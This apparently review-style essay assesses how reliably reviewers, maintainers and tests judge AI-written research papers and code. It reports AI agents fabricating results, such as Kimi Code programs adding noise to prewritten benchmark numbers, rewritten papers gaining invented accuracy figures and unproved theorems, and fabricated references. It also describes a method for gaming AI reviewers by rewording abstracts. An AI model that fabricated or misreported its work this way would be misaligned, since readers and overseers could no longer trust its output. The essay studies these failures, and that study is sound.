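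*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) gives newer evidence that AI can find faults. It uses 124 drafts that experts had reviewed for a Harvard service, which pays them to help academics improve papers before submission. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts. GPT-5.5 and former journal editors compared the reviews blind, and both preferred the AI's in the large majority of cases, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews.

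Former editors of major journals called the human reviews among the best they had seen, so the study is strong evidence that AI can criticise a paper as well as an expert can. But the service told its reviewers not to focus on whether a draft was good enough for a particular journal. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI may be able to improve papers, but argues that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor and trusted human reviewers. King and Worthington didn't measure whether following the AI's advice made papers better.

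### The NeurIPS 2026 experiment

NeurIPS designed a randomised experiment for its 2026 conference to find out how AI help changes human reviews. For each paper, the organisers randomly assign a volunteer reviewer to work without AI, talk freely to a language model on the review site, or use the model with more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which of these the reviewer did. The organisers record the reviewers' full conversations with the model and include only papers whose authors have consented.

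NeurIPS doesn't appear to have published any results yet. The results should show whether AI help improves a review, but not how well AI reviews alone, since a human takes part in every condition. Reviewers in the first condition could use their own chatbots, as some did at ICML despite the ban. That would make the difference between conditions look smaller. An area chair who hasn't read the paper closely may also give a high rating to a fluent review whose criticisms are wrong.

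EMNLP 2026, a language processing conference, is testing fully AI-written reviews. According to Baumann and colleagues, authors who opt in reply to the human reviews before they see the AI ones, which they then rate for accuracy and relevance. The AI reviews do not affect the decision on the paper.

### AI reviewers as judges of AI research

ScientistTwo's developers reported that two automated reviewers scored its papers higher than accepted conference papers. The AI Scientist's developers use an automated reviewer to show that their system is improving. Scores like these are evidence of research ability only if they depend mainly on the research.

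In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed that AI reviewers' scores depend on the wording of the abstract. Their program wrote several new versions of a paper's abstract, had an AI reviewer score the paper with each one, kept the highest-scoring version and repeated the process up to five times. The rest of the paper, about 96% of the text, stayed the same. One strategy preserved the abstract's exact meaning, another wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and a third exaggerated the paper's claims.

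They tried this on 80 rejected conference papers, half written by humans and half by AI. When the best of the three strategies was taken for each paper, the average of eight fresh reviews rose significantly for about 38% of the papers. With three attempts per paper, chance alone should produce a significant rise in at most about 14%. Where the attack worked, scores rose by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. Scores for the soundness of the research rose too, although the research hadn't changed. The new abstracts often also worked on models other than the one the program had used to choose them.

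Both reviewers were small, cheap models, so stronger ones might be harder to fool. Exaggerated claims may also explain some of the higher scores, and a careful human might have marked those claims down. But the summary-based abstracts, which were meant to describe the paper faithfully, worked best.

Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite whole papers in response to an AI review, without running new experiments. The AI reviewer's scores rose by 0.45 points on average. The researchers inspected five papers that had gained at least a point and found mostly stylistic changes, but one paper now had a section of invented accuracy figures and another had a new theorem without a proof. The AI reviewer gave these two papers higher scores even though they had become less trustworthy.

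A developer could get the same effect without meaning to cheat. If a system revises its papers until an automated reviewer recommends them, it will learn to produce whatever that reviewer rewards, including confident abstracts and perhaps invented results. Suppose the reviewer recommends 90% of good papers and 30% of weak ones. A recommendation then triples the odds that a paper is good. If revision gets half of the remaining weak papers recommended, 65% of weak papers pass, and a recommendation multiplies the odds by at most about 1.5, even if every good paper passes.

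AI reviewers don't always give the same paper the same score. In a University of Auckland study from October 2026, Zongrui Yang's team had AI models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times to only 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%.

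Depending on the model, all ten scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers, so Voss seems too harsh in calling the variation a failure at a reviewer's most basic task. A one-point change matters for a paper near the threshold, but a developer can remove most of the random variation by averaging several reviews. Human reviewers disagree much more, though it would be fairer to compare a model's repeated reviews with those of one human who reviews the same paper twice.

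Averaging can't remove a model's standards and preferences, which vary widely between models. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, the average rating of the same 150 papers ranged from 3.95 to 8.43, depending on the AI reviewer. The strictest reviewer rated 7% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while three others rated at least 96% that highly. For comparison, ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its submissions. A developer could therefore make almost any paper look acceptable by choosing a lenient reviewer.

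Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, found equally large differences on 200 papers that Nature, Science, Cell and other journals had already published. One of the four models recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the papers, and another did so for all of them. When Hamroun planted a serious flaw in each paper, the models caught it between 17% and 60.5% of the time. A model that rejects every paper is consistent, but its verdicts don't help to tell good papers from bad ones. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of AI research agents, uses GPT-6 Astra as its judge partly because it gave 86.5% of submissions the same grade across four runs. The researchers acknowledge that a consistent judge can still disagree with experts, so they also compared its verdicts with experts' criticisms.

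ScientistTwo's developers scored AI and human papers with the same reviewer, which prevents a generous reviewer from favouring one side. It doesn't help if the reviewer prefers the AI's style. As with human judges, developers can control for style by having one model rewrite both sets of papers, and can include papers with planted flaws as positive controls. They should also use several AI reviewers, none of which the AI research system has used for feedback. Anyone tracking progress over time should rescore the old papers whenever the reviewer changes, because new versions of a model can reach different verdicts on the same papers. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) examines this problem.

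## AI-written code

Referees usually have to trust a paper's author about what happened in an experiment. They need less trust to judge a program, because they can run it. Code is therefore useful for checking whether AI work that passes for human work is also competent.

### Telling AI code from human code

Xu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning*, showed 44 software developers 20 functions each (named pieces of a program that each do one job). Half came from real projects, and GPT-3.5 wrote the other half in April 2023 from descriptions of what each should do. The developers had three to five years' experience and saw the code without its comments, the notes that programmers leave for each other. They correctly identified 41% of the AI functions and mistook 42% of the human ones for AI, so their d′ was about zero.

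Instructors and teaching assistants did much better in *Student Mastery or AI Deception?* (2023), where they judged 32 solutions to assignments from two programming courses. They caught 69% of the AI solutions and wrongly flagged 22% of the students', for a d′ of about 1.3, and the more experienced judges did best. But they were comparing AI with students, and they often suspected code because its style looked professional and consistent. They recognized the AI's code partly because it was tidier than a student's, and the same clue would have led them to flag code written by a professional.

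Both studies are about models from 2023, and more recent work on code authorship has mostly tested software rather than people. Developers who use coding assistants every day may now recognise the signs of AI-written code, as the practised freelancers did with news articles, but they may still need a reason to look for them. In Vanderbilt University's *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), 28 developers checked and fixed code written by the assistant Copilot. The half who weren't told where the code came from often didn't realise a model had written it.

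### Why code hides its author

One of Xu's examples is a function that rotates a point around the origin. Trigonometry determines the formula, so the human and ChatGPT versions calculate the new coordinates on two nearly identical lines, with some of the factors in a different order. The human named the function "rotate" and a result "newx", while ChatGPT named them "rotate_coordinate" and "rotated_x". Little else distinguishes the two versions, whereas an essay of the same length would leave the writer dozens of choices.

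The samples were also short. ChatGPT's Python functions averaged 8 lines and 57 tokens, and the human ones averaged 14 lines and 104 tokens. Many projects also run all their code through a formatter, which sets spacing and line breaks by fixed rules and so removes differences that might identify the author.

Formatting code doesn't change its variable names or its comments, which are ordinary prose. In a sample that Xu and colleagues examined by hand, ChatGPT gave variables meaningful names about 98% of the time, while humans often shortened "object" to "o". Some of the developers mentioned long variable names as a sign of ChatGPT, but the group as a whole did no better than guessing.

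The record of how code was submitted can also help show whether AI wrote it. Outsiders usually contribute to a shared project through a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review before merging or refusing it. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, looked for signs of five coding agents in 33,580 pull requests, using the code, the commit messages that describe each change, and the structure of the request. The developers in Xu's study had no such information about how the code was submitted.

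*An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code* (2024) found that detectors built for prose perform poorly on code. In Xu's tests of two such detectors, shown in the table below, Writer classified nearly everything as human and DetectGPT classified nearly everything as AI. The classifier in *SIEVE* (2026), which was trained on 114,186 code snippets, did far better.

| Judge | Code | AI code caught | Human code flagged | d′ |
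|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 developers | Functions without comments | 41% | 42% | about 0 |
| Instructors and assistants | Course assignments | 69% | 22% | 1.3 |
| Writer, a prose detector | Python functions | 12% | 5% | 0.5 |
| DetectGPT, a prose detector | Python functions | 98.5% | 99% | about 0 |
| Classifier trained on code | Snippets in four languages | 97% | 8% | 3.3 |

The classifier's creators warn that its test code came from the same models and prompts as its training code, so the result doesn't show that it works on other models. Accuracy also varies a lot between collections of code. With all comments removed, *LLMSniffer* (Dihan and Muhtasim, 2026) still classified 95% of one collection correctly, but only 78% of another. Orel, Azizov and colleagues considered earlier tests too narrow, so they assembled two million examples from 77 models for *AICD Bench*. Still, the good results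 with comments removed suggest that the developers overlooked real differences between human and AI code.

Code is also becoming harder to label as "AI" or "human". Neither label is right, for example, if a person has rewritten half of an agent's function. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the share of pull requests on GitHub that began with an agent's draft rose from 17% in March to more than 40% in September. Patterson, Wang and Faulkner point out in *HybridCodeAuthorship* that company code is increasingly a mixture, and they want detectors to label individual lines.

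### What running the code adds

Programmers who only read code are poor judges of whether it is right. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested 86 programmers on assertions, which are lines stating something that should be true when the program runs, such as that a list is sorted. They judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, with similar confidence. If they accepted every assertion they didn't judge to be wrong, they accepted 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the incorrect ones, so their approval multiplies the odds that an assertion is correct by only about 1.5. A poor explanation alongside the assertion could make them less accurate and more confident.

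This is why code suits a check of Barnett's premise, that a model whose output can't be told from an expert's must be competent. For most research papers, only another judge can assess competence, and that judge may be fooled by the same things as the first. Code can be checked with a test suite, a set of small programs that call the new code and compare its answers with the right ones, so sensible variable names don't affect the result. When Xu and colleagues looked through 200 of ChatGPT's functions, about 14% were only skeletons, with a comment telling the user to fill in the real code. Without the comment, some of these might pass for human code, but they would fail when run.

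METR, which evaluates the abilities of AI systems, describes a subtler failure. The project hypothesis generates random data for testing Python programs, and someone had asked for it to support type aliases, which are new names for existing types of data. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a fix of a few lines that looked up the original type and generated data for that. The reviewer found nothing wrong with its style, but the fix failed two of the tests because it ignored any custom way of generating data that a user had registered for an alias. A reader who had forgotten about that feature would probably have approved it.

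Tests check only what their author thought of. They can also be too strict, and OpenAI notes that tests taken from pull requests can reject valid solutions because they were written to check one particular change. The model may also have seen the solutions in training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives flawed tests and leaked solutions as reasons for abandoning the field's best-known set of coding problems. Running the code gives a result that doesn't depend on the judge, but someone still has to write good tests and keep the solutions away from the model.

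### Correct code that maintainers would refuse

The type alias fix comes from METR's *Research Update* (2025), which compared automatic tests with manual review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 real issues, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from hypothesis. Each issue had taken the project's maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent couldn't see the tests that came with the human solution, and METR excluded runs in which the agent found that solution online.

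The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests, one per issue, and judged that none could be merged without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other quality problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix one of these four, about a third of the average time the original work took.

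METR would have merged none of the four test-passing attempts, but with so small a sample, the true share it would merge could still be about 50%. The reviewers also knew they were looking at an agent's work, and they weren't the projects' maintainers.

One of the four shows how correct code can be refused. The task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting any grapheme clusters, which are what a reader sees as single characters. A family emoji, for example, is one grapheme cluster, but the computer may store it as several characters joined together. The maintainer's tests contained 26 checks, including ones for emoji with different skin tones, Hindi and Chinese text, and negative positions, which count from the end of the string.

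The agent's function passed all 26 tests. It found every boundary between clusters, then used the list to locate the start and end of the requested piece. The human version counted the clusters with an existing library function, then went through the string and collected the requested ones. METR considered the two functionally identical. Nobody asked the reviewers to guess the author from the code alone, but a competent newcomer to the project could easily have written the agent's version.

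METR still scored it as unmergeable. The agent had written its own code for counting clusters instead of using the existing function, so anyone who later changed how the project counts clusters would have to remember to change both. The agent had also added input checks that METR thought redundant, and its tests, documentation and formatting fell short of the project's standards. METR estimated that fixing all this would take 15 minutes.

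The agent had solved the problem, so the refusal is not a good measure of whether it could. It had not done the surrounding work that a library used by thousands of people needs, though it might have done some of that work if asked. A scientist who wants to run an experiment once could be happy with the agent's function, and would have got wrong results from the tidier type alias fix.

### Adding a human baseline

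A maintainer might refuse plenty of human code as well. For a larger study, METR (2026) paid four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI patches and 47 human patches that the projects had merged, without telling them who had written each one. GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the AI patches for issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI later abandoned. Most of the AI patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also checked 31 that had failed, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of 27 issues.

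The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. This resembles the NeurIPS experiments, where one committee rejected about half of the papers that another accepted. Without this baseline, METR would have blamed the models for every rejection of an AI patch, including those that came from a maintainer's taste or mood.

METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across all issues, including those where the models failed the tests, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

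The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons. Some patches didn't really fix the issue although they passed the tests, some broke other parts of the project, and some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons changed as the models improved. Claude Opus 4 got hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its patches failed only because of code quality, whereas the older model's had failed the tests.

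The adjustment is shaky because it depends on only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be between 54% and 80%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted score between 43% and 63%. Some maintainers may also have recognised patches that were already part of their project, which would make the human baseline too high and the models' adjusted scores too low. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault found in all four successful patches in its earlier study.

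The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise their work. METR expects that better prompts and feedback could fix many of the faults, so it doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. But the choice of judge made a big difference for forecasting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the automatic tests, but the figure fell to about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR warns that both numbers involve extrapolation, but is confident that the model looked much more capable when judged by the tests.

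### Accepted code that doesn't work

Maintainers can also be too lenient. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at pull requests meant to make software faster. Projects merged 41% of the AI agents' pull requests and 80% of the human ones. Part of this gap may have nothing to do with quality, because many of the humans could presumably merge their own work. Projects merged 61% of the human pull requests that no reviewer had approved, against 12% of the agents'. Once a reviewer had approved a pull request, the merge rates were almost the same, at 95% for agents and 96% for humans.

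The researchers then measured the speed of 30 agent fixes that projects had merged. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, and nine made no significant difference or made things worse. Twenty-eight of the fixes came with tests, but in 17 cases the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't have shown that the fix worked. The maintainers could have checked the claimed improvement but apparently often didn't. Acceptance is therefore not automatically a stricter test for code than for papers.

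These results also show that code can be accepted even when it is recognisably AI-written. The researchers could identify the fixes as coming from agents, so the maintainers probably often could too, and they merged two in five. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 people who review code and found that AI authorship alone wasn't a reason to refuse a change. Respondents wanted the change to be limited, a reason for it that made sense for the project, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. But *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which also surveyed 239 practitioners, found that most trusted AI pull requests less at the start, and that they were more likely to withhold approval if they remained unsure. Reviewers under pressure may act differently from how they say they do in a survey.

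Some maintainers refuse code for looking like AI. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined contributions that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. Contributors had disclosed their use of AI in only 14% of cases. Maintainers usually gave no reason for the flag. The reasons they did give ranged from code that wouldn't build to "looks AI to me", a judgment that doesn't show whether the code works.

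### Merge rates and current models

The agents in METR's two studies are now well behind the best available. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that public models have also become harder to measure. Merge rates on real projects depend on much more than the model, so they don't show clearly how much better the newer models are.

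Apache DataFusion, an open-source project for querying data, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes one account that opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb, who reviews code for the project, used to give every contributor careful feedback because a pull request took effort, which showed commitment. He suspects that most new pull requests come from short prompts, with little or no human checking. Much of the code is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has.

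Code with that fault would pass any test suite. The merge rate may also reflect the person who wrote the prompt more than the model. It falls when users submit everything an agent produces and rises when they select and repair its work, however good the model is.

In June 2026, a US export-control order allowed a more direct comparison by cutting developers off from Claude Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks. Most of those using it in Anthropic's coding tool went back to the older Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) reports that Yining Hua of Harvard found their merge rates barely changed. Five model upgrades during the year didn't reliably raise the amount of merged work either, but starting to use a coding agent raised it a lot.

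The models may still have differed in quality. Developers may have corrected the weaker model's mistakes before submitting, or saved the hardest jobs for when the stronger one returned. And if maintainers can review only so many pull requests a week, using a better model can't increase the number merged.

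## When judges see more than the manuscript

Referees can't run a manuscript the way maintainers run code, so some researchers have given judges more than the manuscript, such as the code and logs behind a paper, the results of testing a proposed idea, or a chance to question whoever submitted the work. Others have recruited judges who had already spent months on the same research question. AI work has usually looked worse to these judges, though the extra material isn't always the reason.

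### Checking papers against their files

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three coding agents write 39 computer science papers each. The agents were Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Codex running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code running Moonshot AI's K2.5. Their setup, ResearchArena, gave each agent little more than the name of a field, such as computer vision or compiler optimisation, and some short guidelines. The agent then had to find an idea, run experiments and write a paper, and it did this three times for each of 13 fields. The 117 papers cost about $9 each.

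For manuscript-only review, the researchers used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that scores papers on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10. For artifact-aware review, all three agents reviewed every paper, including their own, with access to the code, logs and output files. The agents also looked up the references online. Two of the researchers then inspected each paper and its files.

When reviewers saw only the text, Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45. A sample of 200 human papers submitted to ICLR 2025, weighted to match the conference's acceptance rate, averaged 5.42. When reviewers could also see the files, Claude Code's average fell to 4.60, and the other agents' averages fell too.

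| Agent | Score, text only | Score, with files | Paper doesn't match files | Fabricated references | Too few experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top venue. When reviewers could see the files, the highest average score was 6, for one of Claude Code's computer vision papers. The reviewers' guidelines define a 6 as marginal and an 8 as an accept.

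A paper counted as not matching its files if it reported numbers that weren't in the output, or described methods or settings that weren't in the code. One of Kimi Code's programs contained prewritten benchmark results and produced its "measurements" by adding random variation to them. Another Kimi Code paper, on privacy, scored 5.30 on its text, about the same as the average rejected human paper, but all three reviewers who could see its files gave it a 0, the score for fabricated or trivial work. The column for fabricated references also counts real works cited with incorrect details.

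Codex was more honest partly because it attempted less. It planned about 6 experiments per paper, compared with Kimi Code's 13, and often called the result a pilot study. Running it on much more powerful hardware didn't improve its scores, so computing power probably wasn't limiting them.

### A reviewer that could hardly tell papers apart

Claude Code's score of 5.45 would mean little even if all its papers had been honest. The Stanford reviewer gave accepted ICLR papers an average of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points. Human reviewers had given the same papers 6.54 and 5.02, a gap of 1.52. Part of the humans' advantage is circular, since the conference based its decisions on their scores. But the tool's gap is also small compared with the standard deviation of its scores within each group, which was about 0.7. This gives a d′ of about 0.4, which means the tool would score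 a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one about 60% of the time.

With 39 papers, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Code's average runs from about 5.2 to 5.7. That range includes the averages of both the rejected and the accepted human papers, so the average score can't show which group Claude Code's papers resemble.

Zhang and colleagues also labelled each of the tool's written reviews as a recommendation to accept or reject. By these labels, the tool recommended accepting 76% of the accepted human papers and 52% of the rejected ones, so a recommendation to accept multiplies the odds that a paper is good enough for ICLR by only about 1.5. It recommended accepting 41% of Claude Code's papers, a smaller share than of the rejected human papers, although Claude Code's papers had the higher average score. Someone could therefore make Claude Code look better or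 worse than the rejected human papers by choosing which measure to report.

The tool also gave higher scores to papers with polished framing and frank admissions of failure, though it could not check the experiments. A pilot study by Codex of 12 programming answers from the website Stack Overflow scored 6.30, well above the average for accepted human papers. Twelve of the agents' papers scored at least 6, which Zhang and colleagues treat as ICLR's threshold. When judges could also see the files, none of those papers averaged more than 5.33.

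### How much the files explain

Both the reviewers and their access to files changed, so the drop in scores may not be due to the files alone. Across all 117 papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.9, Claude Code 3.9 and Kimi Code 5.7. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer, access to the files would seem to have raised the scores. Claude Code and Codex each gave their own papers the highest marks, though Kimi Code gave its own the lowest. Isolating the effect of the files would require the same reviewers to score each paper before and after seeing them.

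Comparisons between groups of papers are safer, because a harsh reviewer should lower the scores of every group. Judged on the text alone, Codex's papers averaged 5.16 in fields that need graphics processors, such as computer vision, and 4.55 in the others. Judged with the files as well, they averaged 4.50 and 4.53. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents can write better-looking papers in established fields such as vision, but that experiments in those fields are harder to run correctly. The manuscript-only reviewer apparently gave credit for the better presentation and missed the problems in the experiments.

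The study also has no human baseline for honesty, because nobody checked the human papers against their files. Human researchers also make copying mistakes and leave out experiments, and METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches. Some human papers would probably fail the same check, though probably not 77% of them.

Access to the files doesn't guarantee a good judgement, either. Claude Code wrote a paper about compilers that reported tests on 87 programs, but its files supported only 20. Reviewers had instructions to treat such a mismatch as grounds for rejection, yet they gave the paper an average of 5.33, only slightly below the 5.60 it had received on its text alone. Another Claude Code paper, on data cleaning, also scored 5.33 with the files in view, although it closely resembled an earlier work that it didn't cite. Reviewers couldn't have discovered that resemblance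 from the code alone.

### Ideas before and after the experiments

Nobody carried out the research plans that the physicists scored. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, however, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had research ideas about language processing carried out.

The ideas came from a study they published in 2024, in which experts rated research ideas without knowing whether a researcher or an AI system had proposed them. The experts judged the AI ideas significantly more novel than the human ones. The system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It produced 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes.

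For the new study, 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours testing an idea and writing a short paper about the results. They chose their preferred topics, and Si and colleagues then randomly assigned each of them an idea. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and the AI had written 24. The researchers could change details such as the datasets but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and the code, still without knowing where the ideas had come from.

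| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, as proposed | Human ideas, after testing | AI ideas, as proposed | AI ideas, after testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas were significantly ahead on all four scores before testing and behind on all four afterwards. With only 43 projects, the differences after testing could be due to chance, so they don't show that the human ideas were better. Several of them become significant if each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence, but that overstates the evidence because four or five reviewers judged each project, so the reviews aren't independent. The study does establish that the AI ideas lost their lead, because their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas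 on every measure.

The human ideas serve as a control for differences between reviewers. Their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness barely changed between the proposals and the finished projects, while the AI ideas' scores fell. The finished projects had new reviewers, who may have been stricter than the experts who scored the proposals, but strictness alone should have lowered the human ideas' scores as much as the AI ones.

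The AI ideas don't seem to have gone to worse researchers either, since reviewers gave both groups almost the same marks for code quality and for sticking to the original idea. People testing AI ideas spent less time on them, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for human ideas. Si and colleagues consider a gap like this normal for a small sample. The shorter time may still have put the AI ideas at a disadvantage, or those ideas may have been quicker to test.

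The change in the effectiveness score is unsurprising, because reviewers first guessed whether a method would work and then saw whether it did. The fall in the novelty score is harder to explain, since testing an idea doesn't make it less new. A full paper may have made it easier to see how closely the method resembled earlier ones, or the reviewers may have marked everything down because the results were disappointing. The tournament may also have contributed to the drop, because it selected ideas that looked good before anyone had tried them.

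A proposal's score was a poor predictor of its score after testing. For the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so the proposals that excited reviewers most tended to become less exciting projects. This is a problem for any test that uses experts' opinions of proposals to measure research ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and ideas from a current one might hold up much better in testing, but a newer model doesn't make human reviewers any better at predicting experiments.

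### Judges with their own answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues gave an AI agent the main question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade what the agent produced. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the unpublished answer, and the judges have already spent months on the question.

The researchers did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's internal weights. The other was about building a detector that warns when a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. For each paper's research question, the agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, separate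 credits for computing, and full access to the web.

The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a reject, and the detector paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject. David Africa, who co-wrote the original personality paper, called the agent's choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that helped, and concluded that no such signal existed.

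The researchers found five recurring failures in the agents' logs. The agents had poor judgement about what makes a publishable result, and relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers criticised their work, they added caveats instead of designing a better experiment. They rarely abandoned an approach and started again. They managed their resources badly and finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. They lost track of instructions over time, so both papers went over the nine-page limit.

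According to the logs, the projects went wrong early. The agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The agent working on the detector rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had 110 hours left before its original deadline, but it never changed direction again and wrote a paper about the negative result.

The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of hours of experiments on rented processors and fixed nearly every technical problem by themselves. Nine of the eleven people who answered a survey question beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. As in the study by Si and colleagues, the ideas looked good before anyone tested them, and the finished research was disappointing. But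 here the agent also chose and ran the experiments, so weak ideas may not be the reason.

The researchers also found no evidence that the agents misrepresented results to make the papers look better. In five cases, a subagent, a helper given a task by the main agent, invented or misreported a result, but the main agent caught the problem each time. So these papers were bad even though they would probably have done well in ResearchArena's check against the files.

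### What the authors' knowledge added

The authors graded finished papers, so most of the faults they named were visible in the text. An AI reviewer that saw only the PDF noticed many of the same faults and never recommended acceptance. An ordinary referee might well have rejected both papers, if only because both were too long and the personality paper had no figures in its main text.

Expert knowledge seems to have helped mainly with deciding which faults mattered. The authors considered the hand-picked examples among the worst problems. The AI reviews listed these examples alongside many minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer was again the most lenient judge. It recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this verdict in their final reports.

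The researchers also needed the logs to find out why the agents had failed, and spent over a hundred hours reading them. A manuscript can show that a dataset is too small, but not that the agent had days left to find a better one.

### How far to trust two rejections

Two papers are a small sample. NeurIPS committees reject about half of the papers that another committee accepts, so even a capable agent might satisfy a reviewer only half the time. If a weak agent never does, two rejections lower the probability that the agent is capable from 50% to 20%, which is a substantial drop but doesn't rule out that a capable agent was unlucky. The detailed account of how the agents failed is more convincing than the number of rejections.

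The judges could also have been unfair. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had their own answers to defend, and they were co-authors of the evaluation. The researchers who led it say they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. But for prejudice to have kept the papers out of the top half of the scale, it would have to have lowered one paper's score by at least two points and the other's by at least three. The judges don't seem to have been that hostile, since they praised the literature reviews and gave the personality paper 3 out of 4 for originality.

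Prejudice could have had a smaller effect. The agents' own AI reviewers mostly returned a "Weak Reject", milder than the authors' verdicts. The researchers attribute this to the AI reviewers being too generous, but the authors could equally have been too harsh. To check, the authors could grade a paper on the same question by another human team, without being told whether a human or an AI wrote it.

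The task may have encouraged a weak paper, because the agents had to submit something even if they had nothing worth publishing. They also had only days for work that had taken the original authors months. The researchers doubt that more time would have helped, since the agents didn't use all the resources they had.

Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken. The researchers repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent program, Codex, and saw many of the same failures. This agent did find a real dataset to work with, but spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had to stop with nearly 100 hours left. The researchers couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

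They planned to repeat the evaluation with more papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. In an essay about the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they also say they want "adversarial collaborators" on the core team, which should help counter their own leanings. No results from these follow-ups appear to have been published yet. The two rejections are therefore evidence about agents from mid-2026, and today's agents could do considerably better.

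### Questioning the people behind a paper

A judge can also ask authors about their paper. In August 2026, Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of TMLR, picked ten submissions that he would normally have rejected without sending them to referees, and invited their authors to talk about them. 机器之心 reports that one author withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one didn't turn up. Shah met the other seven papers' authors.

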